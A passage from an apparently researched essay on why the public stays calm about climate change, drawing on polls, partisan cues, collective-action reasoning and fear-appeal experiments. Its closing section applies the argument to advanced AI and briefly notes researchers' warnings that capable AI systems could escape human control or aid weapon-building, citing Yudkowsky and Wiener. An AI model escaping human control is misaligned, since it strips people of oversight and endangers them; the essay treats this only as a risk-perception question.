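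These figures are differences between actual and expected deaths, so they depend on the baseline. National totals also cannot show that the people who died on the roads were the ones avoiding planes. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a critique that borrows Gigerenzer's title, asks whether he made the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, partly answered this by comparing regions. Road deaths had risen most where driving had increased most. Driving had increased more near New York, and especially in places with more highways and more cars per person.

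So the number of deaths depended on how easily people could drive as well as how frightened they were. Spain shows this too. After bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no matching rise in fatal road accidents.

It is much harder to say how much of the fear came from intent, because the attacks were also sudden, killed thousands of people in one morning and appeared on live television. Gigerenzer emphasises many people dying at once, and Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reports his observation that many people refuse to fly after major plane crashes in general. Gilbert, by contrast, predicts that few people would remember the date if lightning had brought down two planes over New York. Something similar happened in November 2001, when an airliner crashed by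 accident in Queens and killed 265 people. Few people outside New York could name the day. But that crash killed less than a tenth as many people as the September attacks, and nobody watched it live, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of intent.

Intent can also be a good reason for fear. A successful hijacking reveals a group that may try again and will look for weaknesses in any new defences, whereas one lightning strike does not make the next more likely. Someone who worries more after an attack than after an equally deadly accident may be responding to this information. People who exaggerated the losses from the water shortage did not have this justification, because those losses had already happened.

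### Pandemics

New diseases alarm people even though no one intends them. According to a Cato Institute commentary, during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa about 20% of Americans worried that they would catch the disease and up to 43% that a loved one might, although only a few cases occurred in the United States. The commentary reports similar levels of fear about swine flu in 2009 and attributes both to media coverage.

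The fear of swine flu in 2009 is hard for Gilbert to explain, because he attributes calm about influenza to the absence of intent, and swine flu was an equally unintended strain of influenza. Unlike ordinary influenza, which returns every winter, the strain was new.

Gilbert could reply that a pandemic is at least imminent and fast, and that a threat needs only some of his four features to cause alarm. Climate change would still lack all of them. This version of his argument fits the facts better but makes intent much less important, since it implies that an impersonal hazard can cause alarm if it arrives quickly enough.

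### Companies as culprits

Whether people see an enemy behind a hazard depends partly on how they describe it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that smoking kills more than 100 times as many Americans each year as the September 11 attacks did. They attribute the milder reaction to choice, since smokers get something they want in return for the risk. Critics of the tobacco industry instead describe companies that knew their product was deadly and hid it. In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades.

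People did not need to see the tobacco companies as villains to take smoking seriously. In the risk studies of the 1970s, laypeople already judged it almost as risky as experts did, long before most of the industry's internal documents became public in the 1990s. Many Americans had also quit by then. But smokers can protect themselves by quitting, whereas no one can escape climate change through their own actions alone. Anger at a company may matter more when people can reduce a danger only by demanding that somebody else act.

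Campaigners have made a similar case against fossil fuel companies. Exxon's scientists were projecting global warming by the early 1980s, and the company later questioned the science in public. People may regard the harm as intentional even though an oil company does not sell petrol to warm the planet. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who is told that a profitable programme will harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment at all and approves the programme. Asked whether he had harmed the environment intentionally, 82% said that he had. When the side effect was good for the environment, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. Later experiments with more varied scenarios found the same asymmetry.

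If people believe that a company intended the damage it knew about, Ames and Fiske's results suggest that they will also see the damage as greater. The chief executive in their experiment hurt his employees to get something else he wanted, which makes him more like an oil executive than a terrorist. Climate change is more complicated because the oil company's customers burn the fuel. A driver who hears that emissions are a crime may suspect that she is an accomplice, and Markowitz and Shariff's argument implies that she will protect herself by doubting the charge.

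### Negligence

Negligence falls between malice and pure accident. A negligent person causes harm that they did not foresee but should have. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a 2026 paper on political hostility, defines an intentional act as one whose consequences the person both knew and desired. It explains that people blame intentional harm most, but they also blame someone for unforeseen harm if they believe the person could or should have foreseen it.

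The carbon monoxide deaths in Rudski and colleagues' survey are probably an example, since the gas typically comes from a faulty furnace that somebody should have repaired. In the second group, 56 people held the perpetrator more responsible in the carbon monoxide version and only 6 in the heatwave version. The majority who were more outraged by the gas than by the heatwave was about as large as the majority who were more outraged by the stabbing than by the dog bite. A charge of negligence may therefore provoke people almost as much as one of malice.

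Governments that ignored decades of forecasts are easier to accuse of negligence than of malice. But the furnace had one owner and thirty identifiable victims, whereas billions of people have added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. Most added too little to have caused any particular death, and it is hard to say which people had a duty to stop.

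## Political explanations, and whether the public is unalarmed

The explanations so far have mostly traced public calm to how human minds respond to certain kinds of hazard, but concern about the same hazard can also differ sharply between political groups. In March 2026, only 6% of American Republicans worried "a great deal" about global warming, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Among Democrats, the figure has averaged 69% since 2017. Warming is equally slow and statistical for both parties, so those properties can't account for the difference.

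Political explanations start from differences like this one. Some concern why people don't worry. Others concern why worried people do nothing or why governments don't respond to them, and these would apply even if the public were alarmed.

### Group identity

In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether people underestimate the risk of climate change because they know too little science and rely on intuition instead of analysis. If so, people who know more science and handle numbers better should be more concerned. The researchers asked 1,540 American adults to rate from 0 to 10 how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity. Participants also answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved 14 mathematical word problems.

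The average rating was 5.7. People who scored higher in science and mathematics gave slightly lower ratings, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. These correlations are tiny, but the idea predicts positive ones.

Values mattered far more than reasoning ability. Kahan and colleagues compared people who favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference with people who want more equality and more collective responsibility. The first group rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and the second at 7.4. The gap was largest among the best reasoners. It should have been smallest among them if people fell back on their group's opinion only because they couldn't follow the evidence. Better reasoners were slightly more concerned in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less concerned in the hierarchical one (−0.12).

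Kahan and colleagues explain this by what a person stands to gain or lose from an opinion. Someone who works at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City can't change the climate by worrying about it, but his coworkers may shun him if he does. He therefore benefits from sharing their view, and a skilled reasoner is better at finding evidence for it. They call this interpretation provisional and say it needs to be tested by experiment. A survey can't rule out another possibility, that people who know more science also follow politics more closely and so know better what their side thinks. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that Americans seemed to divide by party only as they acquired information and learned where party leaders stood.

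More recent polling repeats half of the pattern. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which education was associated with beliefs about climate change only on the left. The lack of an association on the right doesn't contradict the earlier result about conservatives, because education is a cruder measure than a test of science and mathematics.

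The 2012 study counts against the view that people are calm because they reason poorly. It is weaker evidence against Weber, because Weber never expected good reasoners to be more worried and because the participants rated the size of a risk, not their worry about it.

The study also explains a division within one country, not the average level of concern. If every participant had given a rating two points lower, the gap between the groups and every correlation would have been the same. Something else has to explain why the average was 5.7. Kahan and colleagues accept that other obstacles exist, including weaker feelings about risks that seem remote.

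### Politicians and the media

Democrats and Republicans in the United States disagree more about the cause of global warming than they used to. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause. In 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. Twenty-five years is too short for evolved habits of mind to change, but long enough for politicians to change what they say. Political scientists use the term "elite cues" for signals from politicians, parties and media about which issues to care about and what to think of them.

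Concern about climate change also rises and falls too quickly for fixed features of human psychology to explain. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about it was 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007 and 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. To explain such swings, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010. They compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, elite cues and the work of advocacy groups on both sides.

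Elite cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the most important influences included Democrats' public statements in favour of action, Republicans' votes against environmental laws, unemployment, and how often *The New York Times* mentioned Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely depended on what politicians did and on the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

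These results call for caution, partly because nine years contain only 36 quarters, which is very little data for so many possible influences. Brulle and colleagues mention in a footnote that when they added the previous quarter's concern to the analysis, nothing else had a statistically significant effect. They left it out because it can hide real effects, which is defensible, but their results depend on that choice. Politicians also read polls, so Democrats may have talked about the climate because voters were already worried. And the result for the economy fits poorly with Mildenberger and Leiserowitz's finding that personal and local hardship did little to explain the decline after 2008.

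Carmichael and Brulle's *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* extended the data to cover 2001 to 2013 and found, contrary to the earlier result, that weather did influence concern, along with elite cues, advocacy and the economy. One possible reason is that the longer period includes 2012, when most Americans told Gallup that their winter had been unusually warm and the share who worried a great deal was at least five points higher than the year before. The same thing happened in 2016 and 2017.

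A recent fall in media coverage allows a rough test of whether worry depends on it. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, found that 39% of Americans reported hearing about global warming in the media at least once a month in 2026, down from a peak of 57% a few years earlier. Yet 44% worried a great deal that year, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Perhaps people who are already worried don't need constant reminders to stay worried. Gallup suggests that the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy may have kept concern high, in which case some people were reacting against a cue from the party they oppose.

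### Organised opposition

Companies that sell coal, oil and gas could lose a great deal from limits on emissions, so each has reason to pay to oppose them. Most people who would benefit from the limits gain too little individually to hire a lobbyist. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that this imbalance gives small groups with a lot at stake an advantage over large ones.

American companies and trade associations founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and used it to campaign against binding emissions limits for more than a decade. In 1998, a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science.

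Such campaigns can work by making the public doubtful, which would help keep it calm. They can also work by persuading legislators directly, in which case public feeling hardly matters. Their effect on public opinion is hard to measure. Companies probably spend most when concern is rising, so spending and concern could rise together even if the spending was holding concern down. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Brulle and Jenkins argue that education alone is unlikely to produce sustained support for action, partly because of vested economic interests, but this is an argument about strategy, not an estimate of the campaigns' effect on public opinion.

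Federal policy has diverged from public opinion. In April 2026, 77% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, including 56% of conservative Republicans, according to the Yale and George Mason report on politics and policy. By then, the federal government had weakened its limits on power plant emissions. This gap does not establish that the public was calm or that lobbyists were responsible. Many voters approve of a rule without caring enough to base their vote on it. In the same survey, 59% said that a congressional candidate's position on fossil fuels would not decide their vote.

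### Worry without a reason to act

A person can be very worried about the climate and still see no point in acting alone. Suppose each of a million people can pay $100 to prevent $300 of damage, and the savings are shared equally among them all. If everyone pays, each person spends $100 and saves $300. But someone who pays alone spends $100 and gets back $0.0003, because the rest of the $300 goes to everyone else. Economists call this a collective action problem.

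Even if she becomes more afraid and decides that the damage is ten times worse than she thought, her own share of the benefit rises only to $0.003. On this account, a campaign could frighten people without changing what they do.

Polls suggest that many people see the problem in roughly this way. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that, among Americans who thought climate change was doing at least some harm, far fewer said that ordinary people could make a big difference than said the same of large companies or the federal government. Ipsos' *Earth Day 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who said individuals must act fell from 72% in 2021 to 61% in 2026, although 75% said they felt vulnerable to climate change.

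Government can overcome the collective action problem by passing a law that requires everyone to contribute at once. Telling a pollster that you support such a law takes almost no effort, so the problem shouldn't reduce support in surveys. But it can discourage people from campaigning for the law, because campaigners give up their own time for a result everyone shares. Only 2% of American registered voters said they were taking part in a campaign to make officials act on global warming, though another 29% said they definitely or probably would join one. In addition, 37% were at least moderately confident that people like them, working together, could affect what the federal government does.

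Those figures fit the collective action account, but people overstate what they would do. A person who says she would probably join a campaign may be giving the answer that sounds better.

A country that produces 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions pays the full cost of cutting them but gets only part of the benefit, so its citizens have reason to care whether other countries will cut theirs too. Many no longer expect them to. In Pew surveys, the share of Democrats who said the United States and other countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026.

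### High concern and low salience

All these accounts are meant to explain why people aren't alarmed, or why alarm has so little effect. Whether the public appears unalarmed depends heavily on the survey question. The table compares answers from surveys about worry with answers from surveys in which people rated or named national problems. The ratings come from Gracia and Shepard (2026), in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, and the problems Americans named in their own words come from Gallup (2026). Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers other countries.

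| Question | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you worry about global warming? (Gallup) | Americans, March 2026 | 44% a great deal, 22% a fair amount |
| How worried are you about global warming? (Yale and George Mason) | Americans, April 2026 | 29% very, 37% somewhat |
| Is climate change a very big problem for the country? (Gracia and Shepard) | Americans, April 2026 | 39% yes, ninth of 13 problems |
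| What is the country's most important problem? (Gallup) | Americans, March 2026 | Less than 0.5% named the environment, pollution or climate change |
| What is your country's most important problem? (Gallup) | Adults in 107 countries, 2025 | A median of 3% named the environment or climate change |

Gallup collected the 44% figure and the figure below 0.5% on the same dates, 2 to 18 March. Nearly half of Americans were worrying a great deal about a problem that almost none mentioned in response to the open question. That question allowed more than one answer, and the answers add up to 133%.

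Part of the apparent lack of alarm comes from asking people about their country's problems now. The World Economic Forum's *International threats* (2015) reports that climate change was the most widely feared of six global threats in a 40-country Pew survey that year, although people in Europe and the Middle East were more likely to name the terrorist group ISIS. In Ipsos surveys, climate change ranks around 11th among people's current worries, behind inflation, crime and unemployment, but first among global risks for the next five to ten years. A slow hazard ranks low among today's urgent problems, even for people who expect it to be worse than all the others.

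Climate change may also have become less salient while worry about it held steady. In Research!America's *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*, 28.1% of Americans surveyed picked climate change as one of the country's three most serious issues in 2023, and 14.5% did in 2026. The options seem to have changed between those years, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But the direction matches the drop in media coverage, and a similar shift occurred early in the pandemic, when people mentioned the climate less without reporting much less worry about it.

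People say they are worried when surveyed, but it is less clear whether they are worried enough to act or demand action. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 69% of Americans said they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends.

### Support that people don't expect from each other

The best evidence of worldwide support for action on global warming comes from the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk, who surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Those countries contain 92% of the world's population, according to IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey*. Of those surveyed, 89% wanted their government to do more about global warming, 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income.

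People in every country underestimated how many of their compatriots would give 1%. Our World in Data reports that the average guess was 43%. The economists told the climate website Carbon Brief that most people were willing to give in 114 countries, but that in 110 countries most people believed that only a minority were willing (Evans, 2024, *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'*).

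Andre and colleagues think this matters because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect others to contribute. Suppose that 69% of people would pay if they expected at least half of the population to pay, and that the rest would never pay. If everyone guesses that 43% will pay, nobody does, and the lack of payment seems to confirm the low guess. If everyone guesses 69%, then 69% pay, even though people are no more worried than in the first case.

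The guesses might be less mistaken than they look, though. Saying yes to a pollster doesn't commit anyone to paying, and some of the 69% would surely refuse if they actually had to. A respondent who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many people would really pay. Part of the gap would then come from people exaggerating in surveys. Andre and colleagues warn that general willingness is not the same as support for a particular policy, which also depends on whether people think it is fair and effective. In a separate American sample, however, people who wanted more political action were also much more likely to support measures such as a carbon tax.

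### Where the explanations disagree

The psychological and political accounts can both be partly true, but they predict different things in several cases.

| What to observe | If the nature of the hazard causes calm | If politics causes calm |
|---|---|---|
| Parties in one country | Similar levels of concern | A wide gap, widest among people who follow politics |
| Change over a few years | Concern rises after disasters and unusual weather | Concern follows what politicians say and do |
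| Differences between countries | More concern where people have felt more heat | Less concern where fossil fuel companies are powerful or the main parties disagree |
| Slow hazards that parties don't argue about | Calm | Less calm, if party conflict is the cause |
| People whose own party urges action | High worry at most, and low salience | High worry and high salience |

The American evidence on parties clearly supports a political explanation, but the evidence on change over time supports it less clearly because weather also seems to matter. Comparisons between countries have settled little so far. Andre and colleagues found that people were more willing to pay in hotter and poorer countries, with an average of 62% willing in the richest fifth of countries. People in hot countries have more experience of dangerous heat, which could explain this pattern, but rich countries also depend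 more on fossil fuels and can better afford to adapt. It would be useful to compare countries with similar climates and incomes but different party politics.

Many people's neglect of radon is hard to explain by party conflict alone, because no party defends radon. But politicians seldom talk about it, so the example is compatible with the view that people worry mainly when their leaders tell them to.

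Democrats are the most informative group. Their leaders have urged action for decades, most of them accept the science, and most worry a great deal. Yet in Gallup's March poll, fewer than 2% of Democrats named the environment as the most important problem, even assuming that every American who named it was a Democrat. Neither disbelief nor hostile cues can explain that. Their leaders may have spent more time talking about prices, health care and Donald Trump. If that is the reason, supporters of parties that campaign mainly on the climate, such as the European Greens, should be much more likely to name the environment first. If they rarely do either, it becomes more likely that a slow hazard loses out to urgent ones whatever politicians say.

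## Whether vivid warnings produce alarm and action

Surveys can show that worried people do more about a hazard, but not that worry makes them do it. Experiments can test this more directly. If people stay calm because a slow hazard gives them nothing concrete to fear, a message that supplies a frightening picture should alarm them, and if alarm drives action, they should then act. In 2006 Weber suggested simulating the effects of warming on people's home regions, though she warned that worry might be "necessary but not sufficient" for protective behaviour.

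The theory is that the message causes worry and worry leads to action, and either step can fail. If a film about floods leaves its viewers calm, their inaction is no evidence about whether worry leads to action. The experiment with the freezing lake tested neither step.

### Eleven treatments in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven treatments proposed by behavioural scientists. The study randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the treatments or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

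Two treatments supplied the kind of cue Weber thought was missing. One tried to reduce psychological distance. Participants read about two recent disasters in their own region, which for Americans were the 2021 heatwave and Hurricanes Harvey and Irma. They ticked the parts of their lives they thought climate change affects, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. Then they described what the consequences would be like for their family and community if those consequences were happening today. The other used a "doom and gloom" style, with pictures and a text about drowned cities and worse terrors within a young adult's lifetime.

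Afterwards, all participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they did a tedious task in which they searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

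| Outcome | Reducing distance | Evoking negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Up 2.3 points, the most of any treatment | A smaller rise or none |
| Support for climate policies | Up among people with moderate or strong belief | Down among people with weak or moderate belief |
| Willingness to share the post | Up, but by less than 12.1% | Up 12.1%, the most of any treatment |
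| Trees planted | Down | Down |

A different treatment raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. Participants wrote a letter about what they had done to protect the planet, addressed to a young child who would read it as an adult in about 2055.

The gloomy text made people much more willing to share a message, which takes a click, but not to do tedious work. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for any treatment to raise it. The distance treatment increased belief even among people who started below 35, which fits the idea that such messages mainly help the minority who are not yet convinced.

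The fall in tree planting is harder to interpret. The treatments that reduced it were also the longest, and people who had signed up for a 15-minute survey may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each treatment took, five treatments increased tree planting, but the distance and gloom treatments were not among them. The adjustment is imperfect because people who linger over a treatment may differ from people who rush. In addition, about half of participants finished all eight pages, so they could not have planted more trees however worried they were.

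The experiment's four outcomes did not include worry, so it can't show whether the distance treatment frightened people who then did nothing, or never frightened them. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that messages about terrible consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile.

### Fear without a way out

A fear appeal is a message that frightens people with a threat and recommends a way to respond. Pictures of diseased lungs in anti-smoking campaigns are an example. Psychologists have long suspected that such messages can fail. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions in 1953. People may stop paying attention, become hostile towards the person delivering the message, or avoid the subject afterwards by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

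Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, predicts when a warning will produce alarm and action. A person first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she ignores the message. Otherwise, she becomes frightened and considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that people who are confident on both counts tend to deal with the danger (danger control). People who are not confident tend to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, minimising the threat or rejecting the message (fear control).

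A leaflet about radon can frighten a homeowner and then tell her to buy a test kit and, if necessary, install a fan. A description of drowned cities can't offer her a comparable remedy. She can insulate her house to reduce her emissions, but they are far too small to decide whether the cities flood. On Witte's account, a more vivid description could make her more likely to avoid thinking about the threat.

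*Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (2024) applies a similar idea to elections in a mathematical model. Voters in the model have a motive to ignore evidence that climate change is severe, because believing it makes them anxious. If severe climate change is portrayed as catastrophic, they ignore all such evidence. Politicians who want to win office then ignore their own information too, and choose policies suited to mild or no climate change. If the portrayal is more moderate, voters can accept bad news, and policies that match the real danger remain possible.

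The gloomy text reduced support for climate policies among less convinced participants, which is consistent with both accounts. But sceptics could also have thought the text exaggerated and trusted it less, without feeling any fear. The text made even sceptics more willing to share the post, although people trying to avoid a subject don't usually bring it up with their friends.

There is little evidence from health campaigns that fear appeals backfire. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they told people how to protect themselves, as Witte would expect, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they did harm.

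Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes the dispute, in which Kok and colleagues maintain that they work only in very rare cases. The question is hard to settle partly because researchers seldom measure behaviour. In *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. Its researchers compared tetanus flipcharts with and without frightening content and found no difference in uptake.

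The meta-analysis is also less informative about slow hazards than its size suggests. Most of its studies concern health risks that people can reduce themselves, such as by quitting smoking or getting a check-up. Their average effect doesn't show what fear does when no individual can avert the harm, which is when Witte's model predicts that frightening warnings will fail.

### One action, then relief

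Weber proposed that worry might also achieve too little because of the single action bias, a tendency to take one step against a worrying risk and then stop, even when further steps would help. She suggested that fear works like a warning flag that comes down after any protective action, even if a better one was available.

She first described the bias in 1997, based partly on surveys of farmers. Farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s typically changed how they farmed (by irrigating, for example), changed how they priced their crops, or lobbied the government, but they hardly ever did more than one of these. In the later Argentine research, farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have crop insurance (−0.47).

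Sensible farmers might show the same pattern without any bias. A farmer who can store grain from a good year needs less insurance against a bad one, and a farmer who spends money on a silo has less left for pipes. To distinguish the bias from ordinary budgeting, researchers would have to show that worry fell after the first step and that the farmers then neglected further steps worth taking, and the correlations don't establish either.

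Weber's other example comes from a 1991 study of radiologists, who often stop searching an X-ray after finding one abnormality and so miss others. Worry is a doubtful explanation, because a shadow on a patient's lung does not threaten the radiologist. Vision researchers have since renamed the effect "subsequent search misses", because people often keep looking after the first find and still overlook the second. This suggests that the cause is limited attention rather than relief from fear.

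Later evidence gives single action bias little support, though none of it is a direct test. In the 63-country experiment, people who agreed to share the post planted more trees than those who did not, in the control group and in all eleven treatment groups. They should have planted fewer if one action reduced the urge to take another. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider the result more consistent with one action encouraging the next. But people who care about the climate tend to do more of everything, which could hide a single action bias, just as a general tendency to worry could hide a finite pool of worry. A direct test would involve frightening people, randomly choosing some of them to take one protective step, and then measuring how worried they still were and what they did next.

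The pandemic produced almost the opposite of the pattern Weber described. *Development and cross-national investigation of a model explaining participation* reports a study of COVID-19 precautions in six countries, including Italy, Japan and the United States. People who felt more threatened more often took the precautions the World Health Organization recommended. They also more often took "placebo" precautions, which don't prevent infection, and the relationship was almost as strong. These people don't seem to have stopped after one precaution.

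### What turns concern into action

Worried people may see no point in acting alone. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* that people also misjudge which actions matter most, favouring recycling over flying less. If such beliefs are the main obstacle, telling people what works should achieve more than showing them another frightening picture.

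Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested this idea among others in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, with 17 treatments and 31,324 American residents. They mostly measured attempts to influence other people, such as joining a climate group, writing to a representative or donating money. The most consistently effective treatment described successful campaigns, including the Sunrise Movement's work for the Inflation Reduction Act, and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised a combined score for public advocacy by 10 points out of 100 and a combined score for political advocacy by 6. A treatment that combined threat and injustice with the promise that action would help was less effective.

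This comparison doesn't show that fear is less effective than hope, because the two treatments differed in many other ways. The successful one also praised demonstrations and donations shortly before the researchers asked people to commit to marching and to donate. Follow-up experiments tested the belief that action works and the promise of good feelings separately, and both contributed to the treatment's success.

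Another of the best treatments was a grim appeal to the sense that nature is pure and sacred. It described pollution as "tainting our lands" and urged people to act "before it is too late". This treatment increased real donations by about 7% of the maximum possible amount, more than any other. A patriotic appeal was the most effective at getting people to write letters to their representatives, which the researchers delivered. It raised the odds of writing one by 27%, increasing the share of participants who did so from 41% to about 47%.

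These effects may not last. Goldwert and colleagues found no differences between the groups two weeks later, but only about a quarter of the participants answered the second survey, too few to rule out a lasting effect. The messages that researchers cite most often had weaker immediate effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested ten of them on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

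Small effects like these are consistent with the claim that worry drives action. Suppose a five-minute text raises worry by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry makes people 10 percentage points more likely to act. Worry would then have a substantial effect on behaviour, but the text would raise the share of people who act by only 3 points. Years of news and bad weather might change worry much more than one text does. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans whom researchers classify as "Alarmed" about climate change rose by 11 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, and suggests that a key bottleneck is now turning concern into action.

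Outside experiments, worry and protective action do tend to go together. Weber cites survey evidence that in countries where people worry more about global warming, they would also accept a larger rise in petrol prices to protect the environment. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* reports that people who saw a higher risk from COVID-19 took more precautions and gave more support to government measures. Such correlations can overstate the effect of worry if, for example, trust in scientists increases both worry and support for restrictions. They can also understate it, because someone who has taken every precaution may feel safer as a result.

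Worry is not enough to produce protective behaviour or policy support. The gloomy text reduced support among less convinced people, and many Americans worry a great deal about the climate without taking part in any campaign. Worry doesn't seem strictly necessary for policy support either. Average support across the 63 countries was 72 out of 100, on a scale that included clean oceans and protected forests as well as carbon taxes, and people can want clean oceans without feeling at risk.

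It is harder to say whether people will make an effort or a sacrifice without worry. The success of hopeful messages suggests that they will, but most Americans already worry at least a fair amount about global warming, so those messages may have given worried people something to do. The results by party are a rough test of this, because few Republicans worry much about the climate. Most of Goldwert and colleagues' treatments had limited effects on Republicans, as we would expect if people need some worry before they act. However, the appeal to purity raised Republicans' scores for financial advocacy by about 7 points out of 100. This measure combined donations with a commitment to leave banks that fund fossil fuels.

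## Whether the climate explanations carry over to advanced AI

Some AI researchers warn that systems more capable than people could escape human control, or help someone build a terrible weapon, and that the result could be as bad as human extinction. Like Weber's climate scientists, they are asking people to fear something that has not happened yet. If psychology explains why people stay calm about climate change, it may also predict that they will stay calm about AI. The argument runs as follows:

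1. Certain features of climate change keep people from becoming alarmed about it.
2. The catastrophe in the warnings about AI shares those features.
3. Therefore people will react too weakly to the warnings.

The first premise is only partly true. Many people say they worry about the climate when asked, and party loyalty explains much of the difference between those who worry and those who don't. A lack of striking events and of bad personal experiences probably keeps people calm, while psychological distance and a limited capacity for worry seem to explain less.

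The second premise may not hold. An AI catastrophe might happen quickly, so AI is not clearly a slow hazard. It is a statistical hazard only in a loose sense, because the probabilities people hear come from arguments and expert judgment rather than a record of past catastrophes. The words "too weakly" in the conclusion are also justified only if the risk is large, which neither premise establishes. The premises alone support only the prediction that people will be calm.

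### Catastrophes without precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early version of the argument based on floods instead of the climate. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft of a chapter published in 2008, cites a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to prepare for nothing worse than the floods they had recently experienced. Dams and levees can therefore increase average yearly damage, because they prevent the regular small floods, people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood does much more damage. Yudkowsky suggests that people may similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it.

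Human extinction is an even harder case than floods. Residents of a flooded town can warn other towns, but extinction would leave nobody to give a warning. Whatever the yearly risk has been, everyone alive to answer a survey has only known a history in which humans survived.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener makes a similar case about rare catastrophes in general, arguing that people misperceive and mismanage those that are too rare to learn from. He contrasts this with the "tragedy of the commons", in which each user of a shared resource, such as a fishery, has an incentive to take too much, but societies can learn from experience to act together. A summary of his lecture at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, lists three main causes. People neglect dangers when they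 can't recall an example (the unavailability heuristic). They feel little for very large numbers of victims (mass numbing). And the law does little to deter people from causing harms too large for any court to make them pay for (underdeterrence).

Wiener also expects experts to be more concerned than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public tends to be more concerned than experts about dangers it has experienced and remembers. He does not consider every precaution worthwhile, because a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

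### Waiting for a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky added a social explanation. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student apparently tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm faces.

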